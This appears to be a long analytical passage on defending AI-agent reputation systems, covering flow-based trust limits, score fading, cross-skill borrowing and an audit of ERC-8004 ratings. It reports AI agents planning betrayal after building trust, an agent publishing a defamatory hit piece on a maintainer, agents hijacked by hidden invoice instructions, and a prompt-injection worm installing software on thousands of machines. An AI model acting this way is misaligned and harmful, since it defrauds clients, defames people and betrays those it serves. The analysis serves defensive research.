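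Malicious buyers can also attack the network by routing payments through honest agents and then filing false complaints to destroy the capacity between them. To do this, a buyer needs links into the honest network, which it can get only by paying honest providers. If paths may have at most six links, each dollar it pays can destroy at most five dollars of capacity. The proof doesn't account for the possibility that the attacker recovers the dollar through a refund. The attacker can also tie up capacity without complaining, by letting its reservations run until the deadline and then making new ones. Zhang and colleagues leave this unsolved.

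Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network derived from Ethereum transfers between owners of registered agents from January to August 2026. The network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, and they assumed that every payer had been satisfied. When they added as many as 10,000 fake identities, the exposure stayed at the capacity of the cut, whereas rules based on total feedback would have authorised 10,000 times as much. This confirms that the accounting works. But they fixed the links into the attacker's region beforehand, so the test does not show how easily an attacker could obtain more links.

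This protection would also block many payments from honest buyers. Only 1.8% of the possible pairs of payer and payee had any path between them. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 payments between connected pairs, none larger than about $12 at the exchange rate they used. Even with generous limits on the length and number of paths, the contract admitted only 50. Of the other 50, the network could not have carried 44 under any limits, and the limits blocked six. The network was also fragile, because removing the single most important link disconnected 12% of the pairs that had a path. In denser artificial networks with six links per agent, the contract admitted every payment under the same generous limits, but no such market exists yet.

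Admitting a payment over a direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees. That is reasonable for customs papers but several times the one-cent payment typical of Anduin's data. Payments to strangers need longer paths and cost more to admit.

The limit also applies only at a given moment, so Foxglove can take more over several jobs. Suppose the importer's agent files positive feedback as soon as Foxglove's papers arrive, weeks before customs examines them. Foxglove charges 2, its whole capacity. The positive feedback releases those 2 units and adds a direct link worth 2 more, so Foxglove can charge 4 for the next job and 8 for the one after. By the time customs stops the first container, Foxglove has taken 14 and can take another 16. If the agent gave no feedback, the capacity would stay at 2, but Foxglove could take that amount again after every deadline. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge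 the problem of fraud that buyers discover late. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to notice fraud, but it also locks up the capacity used in honest trades for longer.

### Whether honest agents give attackers few links

Both systems assume, as earlier work on social networks did, that attackers can create any number of identities but can persuade few honest members to trust them. SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008) used this assumption to decide which accounts to admit. An honest member and an applicant each trace random routes along friendships, and the member accepts the applicant if their routes meet. If only a few friendships connect the fake accounts to everyone else, few of the fakes' routes reach honest members. Some fake accounts still get in. In a network of a million members, SybilLimit admits roughly 10 to 30 for each friendship between an honest member and an attacker,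 so 100 such friendships could let in 1,000 or more.

The premise is uncertain even for people. Alvisi et al., who developed one of these defences, acknowledge in *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense* that a gap remains around the assumptions the theory needs. The premise is weaker still for AI agents, because an attacker can obtain links by selling to them, persuading them or hijacking them.

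An attacker can defeat Anduin's guarantee by selling to honest buyers. The proof assumes that no honest buyer has paid the attacker's provider, on the grounds that such a payment would reflect genuine service. But Foxglove's victims did pay, believing the service was genuine. In the example with Quay, suppose the candidate is Foxglove and the other two customers are honest buyers that it deceived. Its rating with the importer is still 8 under amplified flow, but Foxglove has earned $9 instead of spending $8 to get that rating. The simulated attackers had no deceived customers, so the $8,259 is the price for a fraudster that hasn't yet deceived anyone. AgentValve is stricter because a payment creates a link only after positive feedback, which Foxglove gets only from clients who haven't noticed the fraud.

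A hijacking moves an existing agent to the attacker's side, along with the trust others have placed in it. Before Harbour was hijacked, the cut in the example had a capacity of 2. Afterwards it also includes the links from Quay and Rowan to Harbour, and its capacity is 8, which is all the trust the importer has extended to anyone. AgentValve's theorem still holds, because it limits the loss to the capacity of the links into the attacker's region, wherever that region is. But the limit has quadrupled, and the attacker did not have to pay a fee or create an identity.

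Anduin is vulnerable in a different way, because it assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. If an attacker takes over Quay and its wallet, fake customers can pay Quay and get the money back, so support that used to cost its full value costs only the transaction fees. The attacker could also hijack the importer's purchasing agent and have it pay Foxglove directly, creating the one kind of link that Ramji and colleagues treat as impossible to forge.

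Deceiving people usually takes separate effort for each victim, but one malicious invoice template can reach every agent that reads invoices, and agents that run on the same model may all obey it. The number of links an attacker obtains then depends much more on how many vulnerable agents read the text than on the attacker's budget. Neither paper tests this kind of attack.

A network can still limit what an attacker gains from each hijacking by capping the total trust that any one agent may receive. With a cap of 3, hijacking Harbour would raise the attacker's capacity from 2 to 5, rather than to 8. But the cap would also limit Harbour's honest business, because under AgentValve its clients together could never have more than 3 units of payments to it outstanding. The right cap depends on how often attackers hijack well-trusted agents, which nobody has measured in a working market.

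## Attacks by agents with a genuine good record

Limits on fake identities have no effect on an agent that has one identity, real clients and an honestly earned score. Suppose Larkspur, another customs agent, does 100 jobs well and then steals from its next five clients. Every report about it is true, and its record was a good guide to its conduct until the thefts began.

### Building up trust and then betraying it

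The Beta formula gives Larkspur a score of 0.99 after its 100 good jobs, and the five betrayals lower it only to 0.94. An importer with a threshold of 0.98 would accept Larkspur after the first complaint and refuse it after the second. Harbour, with 400 good reports, would pass until the eighth complaint, so a longer record allows more thefts.

A directory can reduce this allowance by multiplying the weight of all earlier reports by a fixed factor below 1 each time a new report arrives. With a factor of 0.9, even an endless clean record counts as only ten reports, which gives a score of 0.92. Five betrayals then lower the score to 0.58.

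| | No fading, 100 good reports | Factor 0.98, long clean record | Factor 0.9, long clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the betrayals | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Score after five betrayals | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Good reports needed to get back within 0.01 of the old score | 196 | 111 | 34 |
| Typical random variation for an honest agent that satisfies 90% of its clients | 0.03, and shrinking with more reports | 0.03 | 0.06 |

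This makes honest agents' scores noisier, and with a factor of 0.9 no agent can reach the importer's threshold of 0.98, however well it works. Bad reports also lose weight as fast as good ones, so Larkspur needs only 34 good reports to recover, which it could collect from tiny jobs in an afternoon. A factor of 0.98 suits this importer better, because an agent with a perfect record just reaches the threshold and a single complaint lowers its score to 0.96.

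The directory could let complaints fade more slowly than praise, but honest agents receive complaints too. If praise fades by a factor of 0.9 and complaints by 0.99, an agent that satisfies nine clients in ten ends up with a score of about 0.48. Slow fading makes sense for proven theft, which an honest agent doesn't commit, but not for ordinary dissatisfaction.

Some evidence suggests that language-model agents would plan a betrayal without being told to. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o agents play the buyers and sellers in a simulated market. Sellers earned $4 on a high-quality product and $6 on a low-quality one that they advertised as high-quality. Buyers could respond only with a public thumbs up or down. When the researchers asked about their intentions, all the sellers in all five runs planned to cheat near the end of the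 game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. Stated plans are weaker evidence than actual cheating, and the questions may have given the sellers the idea. Human sellers seem to do something similar. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) gives more direct evidence that agents can build trust and then exploit it. It analysed 188 games between language-model agents of *Avalon*, in which some players secretly work against the rest. The saboteurs let early missions succeed to win trust, then sabotaged later ones, in 75% of games when they reasoned at greater length and 36% when they reasoned little. Sabotage was their assigned role, so the result shows ability but gives little evidence of how often a customs agent would betray its clients.

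The risk of losing a deposit can deter an agent that is about to leave and no longer needs a good rating. In a second version of their market, Lei and colleagues let sellers back a claim of high quality with $8. A buyer who received a low-quality product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit, which turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. The average number of fraudulent sales per run fell from 46 to 14. With these amounts, false claims earn less than honest high-quality sales if buyers challenge more than a quarter of them. The deposits made little difference when the researchers told sellers that they faced a price war (8.0 fraudulent sales, compared with 9.8 without deposits). The simulated buyers learned the true quality right after paying, but for customs papers, somebody would have to hold the deposit for weeks, until the container had cleared.

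A relying party can also check the current job, whatever the agent's record. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to debates in which ten agents answer the same question and a program combines their answers. In the paper's example, three malicious agents with high reputations give the wrong centre for a circle and outvote seven honest agents with lower ones. MiniRep compares each answer with the others and has a small language model judge it. A suspicious answer loses weight even if the agent that gave it has an excellent record.

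MiniRep's measured benefit against betrayal is small. In eight programming tests where the attackers built a reputation before attacking, it beat the best of seven other methods, including Beta and EigenTrust, in five, tied in two and lost in one. Each win was by one to three tasks out of 100, which could be luck. In mathematics, MiniRep led by an average of 7.6 points under attack, but it also led by 7.5 points with no attackers, so most of that advantage probably comes from choosing better answers in general. MiniRep also needs several answers to compare, so the importer would have to hire several customs agents for every container.

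### Cheating only on large deals or certain clients

Larkspur could also steal from the start and keep a good score by stealing only on a few valuable jobs. Suppose it does 95 jobs worth $20 each honestly and steals on five worth $2,000 each. Its score is 0.94 if every job counts equally and 0.16 if jobs count in proportion to their value. Lei and colleagues detected an intention to exploit such differences in value in about 23% of cases.

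Weighting by value helps only after the first large theft. Until then, Larkspur's record contains only jobs too small to be worth stealing from, so it is weak evidence of how Larkspur will handle $2,000. A client with a large job should look at the agent's record on jobs of similar size. If the agent has no such record, the client can split the work into smaller jobs or ask for a deposit.

An agent can also cheat only certain kinds of client. If Larkspur serves 1,000 clients and cheats only the 50 who are importing for the first time, its overall score is 0.95, but its score among first-time importers is 0.02. The directory could publish separate scores for different kinds of client, but it would have to guess which groupings matter, and each score would rest on fewer reports. Larkspur would probably choose clients with no specialist who could recognise a wrong tariff code, and many of those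 would never complain. A directory could try to detect this by sending test jobs that appear to come from inexperienced importers.

### Damaging a rival's record

Even if only paying clients can file reports, a well-rated competitor can hire Newbury, receive good work, and falsely report that it made up the tariff codes.

False complaints harm newcomers most. If Newbury has five good reports, two false complaints lower its score from 0.86 to 0.67, whereas they would lower Harbour's only from 0.998 to 0.993. Each complaint, true or false, adds about 50 to the number of good reports Newbury needs to reach the importer's threshold of 0.98.

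An agent can easily produce a detailed accusation. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, closed a code change proposed by an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to take part in every contribution. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts that the agent then researched his past work and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, with invented details. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that Shambaugh believes the agent wrote and posted the article without human direction but can't prove it. He estimated that about a quarter of online commenters took the agent's side, especially where people had linked to its article rather than to his reply.

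The agent was not a commercial rival and did not use a rating system, so the case doesn't show how often agents would defame competitors. But a directory that stores written reviews would keep such accusations permanently beside the victim's name. As Shambaugh points out, refuting a false claim takes far more work than making one. The directory can require a complaint to identify the job and the fault, publish the accused agent's reply next to it, and give less weight to a rater after a specialist rejects its complaint. These rules also make reporting harder for genuine victims, who already have little reason to do it.

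### Carrying a reputation from one skill to another

An agent's record on one kind of work says something about how it will do on similar work. Xia and Wang studied how much a directory should rely on this and how an attacker could exploit it. Their formula estimates an agent's success rate at a skill from its record at that skill and at related ones:

estimate = sum of (W × n × o) / sum of (W × n)

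For each skill, n is the number of jobs the agent has done and o is its average result, from 0 to 1. W is 1 for the skill in question, 0 for unrelated skills, and a smaller number β for related skills. Suppose an agent has prepared papers for tables twice, once successfully, and for chairs 20 times, 18 of them successfully. With β = 0.1, its estimate for tables is

(2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.9) / (2 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.70

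Its two table jobs alone would give 0.50, and all 22 jobs together would give 0.86.

Borrowing evidence between skills helps when agents differ greatly, each has done few jobs at each skill, and agents good at one skill tend to be good at another. Xia and Wang measured this by routing regret, the average amount by which the chosen agent falls short of the best one available for each skill. In a simulation with one job per skill and very different agents, borrowing reduced regret from 0.176 to 0.107. It made little difference when there were plenty of jobs per skill, and borrowing a fixed amount between unrelated skills made the choices slightly worse.

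They then grouped published results for 14 agents on 168 AppWorld tasks by the main app each task used. Choosing the best agent for each app gave an average score of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for always using the best agent overall. Splitting the tasks by difficulty raised the gain from 0.04 to between 0.06 and 0.09. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain was 0.01.

These gains are probably too high. Xia and Wang describe choosing the best agent for each app and measuring its advantage on the same results, so the gain could not be negative. The gain was also larger when they split the tasks by difficulty, which left each agent with fewer tasks per app and made a lucky agent more likely to look like the best. The comparison supports keeping separate scores for each skill, but it does not test whether borrowing between those scores improves real choices.

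The attack is simpler. An agent completes one note-taking task perfectly and has never attempted a phone task. Success at the two skills was strongly correlated among the honest agents, so the directory borrows from one to estimate the other. The newcomer's estimate for phone tasks is

(0.1 × 1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1) = 1

An honest agent that succeeded at 22 of 24 phone tasks, and has no other record, scores 0.92 and loses the work to an attacker whose record on an easy task gives it a higher score. In Xia and Wang's test, an attacker with no ability at phone tasks took them over this way, which raised routing regret from 0 to 0.94. Xia and Wang describe this record as fabricated, but the attacker could also do the easy task honestly, and then verifying its results would not expose it.

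Limiting how many note-taking tasks count doesn't help, because the number of tasks appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels out, so the estimate is 1 whether one task counts or 24. Lowering β fails for the same reason. Xia and Wang also tried basing the amount of borrowing on the measured correlation between skills, but the correlation was genuine and the attacker exploited it. A detector flagged every attacker, but this had no effect until the directory acted on the flag.

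The defence that worked was to borrow nothing from an agent's scores on other skills when rating it on a skill it has never attempted. This returned regret to 0 and preserved the benefit of separate scores for honest agents. An attacker can get around the rule by attempting a phone task and failing, but it then has to outweigh that failure. After one failed phone task, it needed 64 perfect note-taking tasks to win the work, and after two, 64 were not enough. An attacker that can complete one easy phone task does better, because a single success satisfies the rule and leaves its estimate at 1. A directory should therefore require several direct jobs before it borrows, although this is hard on honest agents moving into a new skill, who would gain the most from borrowing.

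The cancellation also depends on leaving out the two imaginary reports, one good and one bad, that the Beta formula adds to every estimate. With them included, the attacker's single note-taking task gives it a score of 0.52 for phone tasks, while the honest agent scores 0.88. The attacker would need 67 perfect note-taking tasks to overtake the honest agent. A limit on how many tasks count would then have an effect, although Xia and Wang did not test this version.

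### Automated reputation farming

In open-source software, a developer's record of accepted contributions serves as an informal reputation, and agents can now build such a record quickly. In February 2026, an agent calling itself Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB and works for the security company Socket. It introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent, mentioned code that other projects had accepted, and offered to work on PouchDB.

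Socket investigated the GitHub account of an AI agent called Kai Gritun. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the account was created on 1 February. Within days it had opened 103 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 95 repositories, and 22 projects had accepted a total of 23 commits. Some of the projects it approached are widely used, including a Cloudflare development kit. Its profile did not disclose that Kai Gritun was an AI agent.

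Socket documented this activity but inferred that the agent was deliberately building a reputation, partly because the account also advertised paid help with the agent platform OpenClaw. The danger it described is still hypothetical. The attacker known as Jia Tan spent years earning trust before planting a backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils in 2024, and Socket fears that an agent could earn the same trust much faster. But Kai Gritun's contributions were harmless and passed human review, and 23 small contributions across 22 projects don't give an agent anything close to the control Jia Tan had over XZ Utils. Socket sells protection against malicious open-source code, so it benefits when people take the threat seriously. In an earlier article, it acknowledged that the Open Source Security Foundation had not seen reputation farming lead directly to attacks.

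Farming for other purposes may already be common. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026), a maintainer, writes that employers value successful contributions. He suspects that many people now ask a model to find projects, look for problems in them and submit the fixes, without using the software. He can't tell how many do this, since the resulting code may be perfectly good.

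Reputation used to take time to earn, which deterred attackers. A project could restore some of that deterrent by counting a contributor's months of activity rather than their contributions, but an operator can run 50 agents in parallel for months. Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch, listed in the *OSS Is Going Just Great* timeline, requires existing members to vouch for contributors. This would stop an unknown agent from approaching 95 projects at once, though an agent that does good work for one maintainer may well get a vouch. Eugene Neelou of the security company Wallarm argued to CSO Online that projects should enforce checks on every change instead of relying on their impression of the contributor. These checks would apply even to a contributor with ten years of good work, so they would have some chance of catching another Jia Tan.

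### Hijacking or buying a trusted agent

An attacker who doesn't want to earn a reputation can take over an agent that already has one. Sending an invoice with a hidden instruction to Harbour takes no more effort than sending it to Newbury, but Harbour has far more clients to rob. In the *Avalon* games, players with high reputations were included in 46% more teams, which gives a rough idea of how much extra access trust can bring. Attackers can use the directory's ranking to choose their targets.

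Some designs further increase the reward for hijacking a reputable agent. Chishti and colleagues propose giving agents with better reputations greater access to data and tools. This makes sense if an agent stays honest, but hijacking the best-rated agent then exposes the most data.

Scores react late to a takeover. Suppose an attacker takes over Harbour, which does five jobs a day, and steals $5,000 from each client, and clients take two weeks to notice. The attacker will have robbed 70 clients before the first complaint arrives. If clients' agents rate each job on delivery, Harbour's score will have risen during those two weeks. Harbour's 400 earlier good reports alone would keep it above the importer's threshold until the eighth complaint, which arrives less than two days after the first. By then the attacker will have robbed about eight more clients. Faster fading could let the first complaint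 push Harbour below the threshold, but would save only about seven of the 78 victims.

If the attacker gains what the clients lose, the first 70 thefts bring in $350,000. An honest owner who earned $50 a job would need 7,000 jobs to make that much, which would take nearly four years at Harbour's pace. A thief could therefore outbid most honest buyers if Harbour's name were for sale.

Software tools with many users are valuable to attackers for the same reason. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* describes an attacker who used prompt injection against a code-review agent to get OpenClaw installed on about 4,000 users' machines before anyone detected it. The installed agents apparently had no instructions to do anything harmful. The users received them through software they already trusted, so the attacker did not have to earn their trust.

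The most dependable way to make a trusted agent less attractive to attackers is to limit what it can do on each job, however good its score. If tight permissions cut the loss from each theft to $400, the same 70 thefts would bring in $28,000, which is less than four months of honest profit. Stopping the attacker before the seventieth theft requires monitoring Harbour's actions as they happen, because no scoring rule can use complaints that clients have not yet made.

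## Auditing a public reputation registry: the case of ERC-8004

Researchers have tested most reputation schemes for agents only in simulations and small prototypes. ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard that gives each agent a transferable token as its identity, allows a more realistic test. Its contracts have been live on Ethereum since 29 January 2026, anyone can use them, and every rating is public. If Foxglove registered there, an auditor could read its 40 glowing ratings and trace who funded the accounts behind them.

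### What the standard records and what it leaves to others

ERC-8004 defines three registries, and each blockchain that adopts the standard has its own copy of them. In the Identity Registry, an agent's token can point to a registration file that describes the agent and lists its services. According to Ethereum's 2025 draft, the standard can prove that a file belongs to an agent, but not that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

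The Reputation Registry holds the ratings. Each rating is a number with up to two tags naming what it measures, such as "uptime". A rater can link to a file with details, such as the task or a proof of payment, but the contract does not check the file. Raters can withdraw a rating, which marks it as withdrawn but does not delete it. Anyone can attach a reply to a rating, so Newbury could answer a false complaint.

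The Validation Registry is meant for stronger evidence. An agent asks a validator to check a job, and the validator posts a result from 0 to 100. The standard leaves the method of checking and any penalties to the validators. Because the agent names the validator, Foxglove could choose one that its own operator runs.

Before launch, ERC-8004's designers loosened the rules on who may rate an agent. Ethereum's first draft, from August 2025, required clients as well as agents to register, and the rated agent had to authorise each client's feedback in advance. A later draft dropped client registration, kept the authorisation and fixed the rating scale at 0 to 100. The deployed contract requires no authorisation and accepts almost any number as a rating. It refuses ratings only from the agent's registered owner and authorised operators.

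Under the looser rule, Foxglove cannot block a victim's feedback by withholding authorisation, but a competitor that never hired Newbury can now rate it. The old rule did little to stop self-praise, since Foxglove's operator could authorise its own accounts.

None of the registries publishes an official score. A program can request an agent's average rating from the Reputation Registry, but must list the raters to include. ERC-8004 leaves more sophisticated scoring to others.

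### An audit of three blockchains

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xihan Xiong of Imperial College London and five colleagues, covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings. They published the study in June and revised it in October.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
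| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Readable rating files with no evidence of a payment or task | 95.4% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Median fee for submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Raters flagged as Sybils | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
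| Ratings that came from flagged raters | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once the flagged ones are removed | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |

The figures count services that the files declare, so the share of working agents may be even lower, although the abstract describes the listed services as live. Many registrations are mass-produced. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half the total. A single sentence about a multi-chain trading agent describes 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain.

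Xiong and colleagues then set four conditions that an average rating must meet before a relying party can treat it as a sign of trustworthiness, and the registry failed all four. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, and each must reflect a real interaction. A few hostile ratings must not be able to move the average at will, and manipulating it must cost more than an attacker could gain.

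### Comparable scales

The standard allows many kinds of measurement, and SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives examples in percentages, milliseconds, dollars and investment returns. Suppose Harbour has a quality rating of 95, a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenues of $1,640. Each entry is legitimate, but averaging them gives 765, a meaningless score that Harbour could raise by responding more slowly.

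Averaging only ratings with the same tag helps, but raters use the same tag in different ways. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4, yet a quarter of them are 86 or higher. Some raters were evidently scoring out of 5 and others out of 100. Averaging a 4 out of 5 with an 86 out of 100 would give 45, which would make an agent with two good reviews look poor.

Some developers have set their own rules, which can conflict. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* requires ratings between 0 and 1. The explorer run by QuickNode (2026), a blockchain access provider, computes its scores from ratings that are between 0 and 100 and carry an approved tag. If a perfect Clicks rating carried one of those tags, the explorer would count it as 1 out of 100.

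Agents rated on more than one chain allow a rough check of whether the scores measure quality. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to compare, but the same agents ranged from 40 to 100 on Base. An importer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about an agent depending on which chain's score it used.

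### Means and medians

Suppose Larkspur has four honest ratings of 78, 79, 81 and 82, which average 80, and its operator wants an average of 90. If the contract capped ratings at 100, the operator would need four fake ratings of 100:

(4 × 80 + 4 × 100) / 8 = 90

The deployed contract has no such cap, so one fake rating of 130 is enough:

(4 × 80 + 130) / 5 = 90

In general, to move the average of n ratings from m to a target t, an attacker submits one rating of

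(n + 1) × t − n × m

The contract accepts ratings from about −10³⁸ to 10³⁸, so even a long record doesn't protect an agent's average from a single extreme rating. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

A median resists this attack. The median of Larkspur's four ratings is 80, and adding one fake rating of 130, or of a trillion, raises it only to 81. But five fake ratings of 100 outnumber the four honest ones and raise the median to 100. At the typical fee on Base, they cost 5 × $0.0027, or less than 1.5 cents. The median does worse here than a mean of capped ratings, which would reach only 91.

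The attacker may need only one account instead of five, because the contract lets an account rate the same agent repeatedly. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found one account that rated the same agent 1,181 times. If each account counted only once, the attacker would have to create and fund four more.

Most agents have too few ratings for either method to help much. The average rated agent had 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain and 4.3 on Base. If an agent's only rating is 80, one rating of 100 raises its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues used 90 as their threshold for a trusted agent and found that one top rating would typically raise an agent above it on all three chains.

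### Ratings without interactions

Xiong and colleagues first checked the files attached to the ratings for evidence that raters had dealt with the agents they rated. Hardly any of the files cited a payment or a task the agent had performed through A2A or MCP.

Some raters may have hired the agent but left out the evidence, so the researchers also checked whether each rater on Base had ever made the kind of digital-dollar transfer that the payment protocol x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they submitted 5.1% of the ratings. This test counts raters who paid some other agent, but it misses people who tried a free service, paid in another currency or rated from a different account. x402 payments therefore support few of the ratings, though some of the other raters may still have used the agents.

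On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file when the study ended, so a client could not have learned from the registry how to reach them. Their owners may have advertised them elsewhere, but it seems unlikely that so many of them had real customers.

Even a detailed file may contain little evidence. In a record from June 2026 on QuickNode's explorer, a rater reviewed the profile of an agent advertised as a detector of Sybil attacks, confirmed that the agent responded, and gave it a "successRate" of 95. Eight days later, according to QuickNode, a second account described its checks in exactly the same words and gave another agent advertised for the same purpose an "accuracy" of 81. These checks cannot measure a success rate or accuracy.

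### The cost of manipulating a score

The typical attack on Base costs $0.0027. Xiong and colleagues compared this with the x402 payments that agents there had received. Among agents with traceable payments, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack, and the mean was $16.74.

The payment totals in this comparison are too low because they exclude money that went into shared wallets or through an escrow service. But an agent's past income doesn't measure what an attacker would gain by changing its score, and the payments don't show that buyers chose agents for their ratings. Few attackers would bother to change a score for a gain of 70 cents, even if the attack were free.

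The ratio would matter more if the registry attracted larger jobs. The fee for a rating is the same whether the client buys a one-cent data lookup or hands over files that a thief could use to do $5,000 of damage.

### Testing the Sybil flag

The finding that most raters are Sybils depends on how Xiong and colleagues identified them. A new blockchain account usually needs a small amount of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so they looked for the account that first sent each rater this money. If that account was also a rater, they traced the funding back to its original source. They also linked matching accounts across the three blockchains. They flagged raters that shared an original source as members of a possible coordinated campaign.

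Foxglove's operator would be easy to catch this way if it funded all 40 rating accounts from one wallet, but honest raters can also share a funder:

- **Exchanges.** Ten importers who have never met may all withdraw their first coins from the same cryptocurrency exchange, which sends them from one large wallet.
- **Platforms.** A company that helps people set up agents may create their accounts and pay their first fees.
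- **Monitoring services.** A business that tests agents automatically may openly run many accounts. Its ratings represent only one opinion, but they need not be dishonest.

Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders because these are often shared infrastructure. That removes some platforms, but an exchange can pay withdrawals from an ordinary account, and the researchers don't mention excluding exchanges. Their registration data show that an apparent cluster can be innocent. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. A similar platform could fund thousands of unrelated raters.

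The researchers also looked for suspicious behaviour among raters with the same funder. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 accounts that submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. Almost three-quarters of these ratings were exactly 70, and the accounts posted 6,295 of them in a single day. These accounts produced 74% of all ratings on the chain, so most ratings there would still be automated even if every other flagged rater were honest.

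The examples from the other two chains account for much less of the total. On Ethereum, nine accounts with one funder submitted 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 then became inactive. These 80 accounts look more like Sybils than any others in the study, but the operator funded them through a smart contract, so the main flag would not catch them through that funding link. Their 800 ratings make up less than 1% of the total on Base and are not enough to establish that the other 94.7% came from coordinated campaigns.

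The ratings that cite payments raise further doubts about the flag. On Base, 770 ratings carried a declared proof of payment, and the researchers' appendix lists 713 of them as flagged. But 669 of the 770 cited a payment code that matches a real transfer. Since only 57 were not flagged, at least 612 flagged ratings referred to real payments.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared proof of payment is weak evidence that a rating is genuine. They may be right, since a rater can copy someone else's payment code or pay itself. But some of the 612 flagged ratings may have come from real customers whose accounts shared a funder. Nearly all of the 669 payments passed through one marketplace's escrow contract, and if that marketplace also funded its users' accounts, the flag would apply to all of those users.

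The effect of the flagged ratings on scores also differed by chain. For agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones typically lowered the score by 7.0 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if Sybils had inflated it, but raised it by 10.3 points on BNB Smart Chain and 9.0 points on Base. Flagged raters on those two chains gave lower ratings than the others did, which is consistent with a campaign against rivals or an automated service that gives nearly everyone a middling score, but not with self-promotion.

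An auditor could test the flag by applying it to ordinary users of the same chain. If half of them got their first coins from a few large exchanges, the flag would mark about half of any large group of honest raters. The 90.6% on Base would then be suspicious only to the extent that it exceeded this baseline. A stricter flag could require a shared funder together with matching scores, tags and timing. It would miss careful attackers but wrongly mark fewer honest customers. Exempting exchanges would also reduce false positives, though Foxglove's operator could then fund its accounts by withdrawing from an exchange 40 times.

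### The defenders' reply

Supporters of ERC-8004 can answer that the audit faults the registry for not doing something it was never meant to do. In Ethereum's 2025 draft, the designers warn that averages over all raters are vulnerable to Sybil attacks. They say the standard contributes by making ratings public in a common format, and they expect many others to build reputation systems on top of it. Under the rules in Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a programming library, requests for an average must name the raters to count.

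This is a fair answer to the attack with one extreme rating, because a relying party that counts only raters it trusts would never include the attacker's rating. But a program can easily satisfy the rule without filtering anything, because the 2025 draft also describes a function that returns everyone who has rated an agent, and the program can pass that whole list back. HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal)*, a specification for collecting reputation data from several sources, stores an agent's average ERC-8004 rating and the number of ratings. Its example record has no field for which raters the average includes, so anyone who uses the stored average cannot tell whether someone filtered the ratings.

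A careful relying party also needs to know which raters to trust, and the importer knows none of them. Xiong and colleagues say that the expected layer of reputation for raters does not yet exist, though some pieces of it do. Helixa computes its own score for agents on Base, and the payment-based ratings in Anduin start from providers that the buyer has already used. A separate Ethereum proposal would let owners of blockchain names publish how much they trust one another. Anyone who bought a name would inherit the trust others had placed in it, although short expiry dates would limit how long that lasted.

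Better scoring cannot make up for missing evidence. If the Sybil flag is right, only 3,026 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base have a usable rating. If the flag is wrong about many raters, more ratings may be honest, but most still have no payment or task that a scoring service could check. One developer on Ethereum's discussion forum called the standard "fundamentally a registry for service endpoints", but by the audit's count, most registered agents do not list a service.

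### Six proposed changes

Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the Ethereum team that proposed the standard, then revised the paper after receiving comments. Their recommendations would move some of the work from scoring services into the standard.

| Recommendation | What it would improve | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Define one test of whether an agent is live, and hide inactive identities from searches | Searches would return fewer placeholders | Run a working but fraudulent agent |
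| Give each tag a unit, a range and a direction, and add a standard tag for overall ratings | Averages would combine like with like | Submit false ratings within the range |
| Use a median or trimmed mean, and limit each rater's influence | One extreme rating, or a thousand from one account, would have little effect | Use several accounts |
| Require a link to a verified payment or task, or at least label ratings that lack one | Raters could no longer invent an interaction for free | Pay its own agent |
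| Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, through deposits or weighting by payments | A cheap rating could not sway an expensive decision | Spend more when the prize is large enough |
| Provide a default Sybil filter, with caps for each funder and group | Relying parties without their own filter would have some protection | Fund accounts from different sources |

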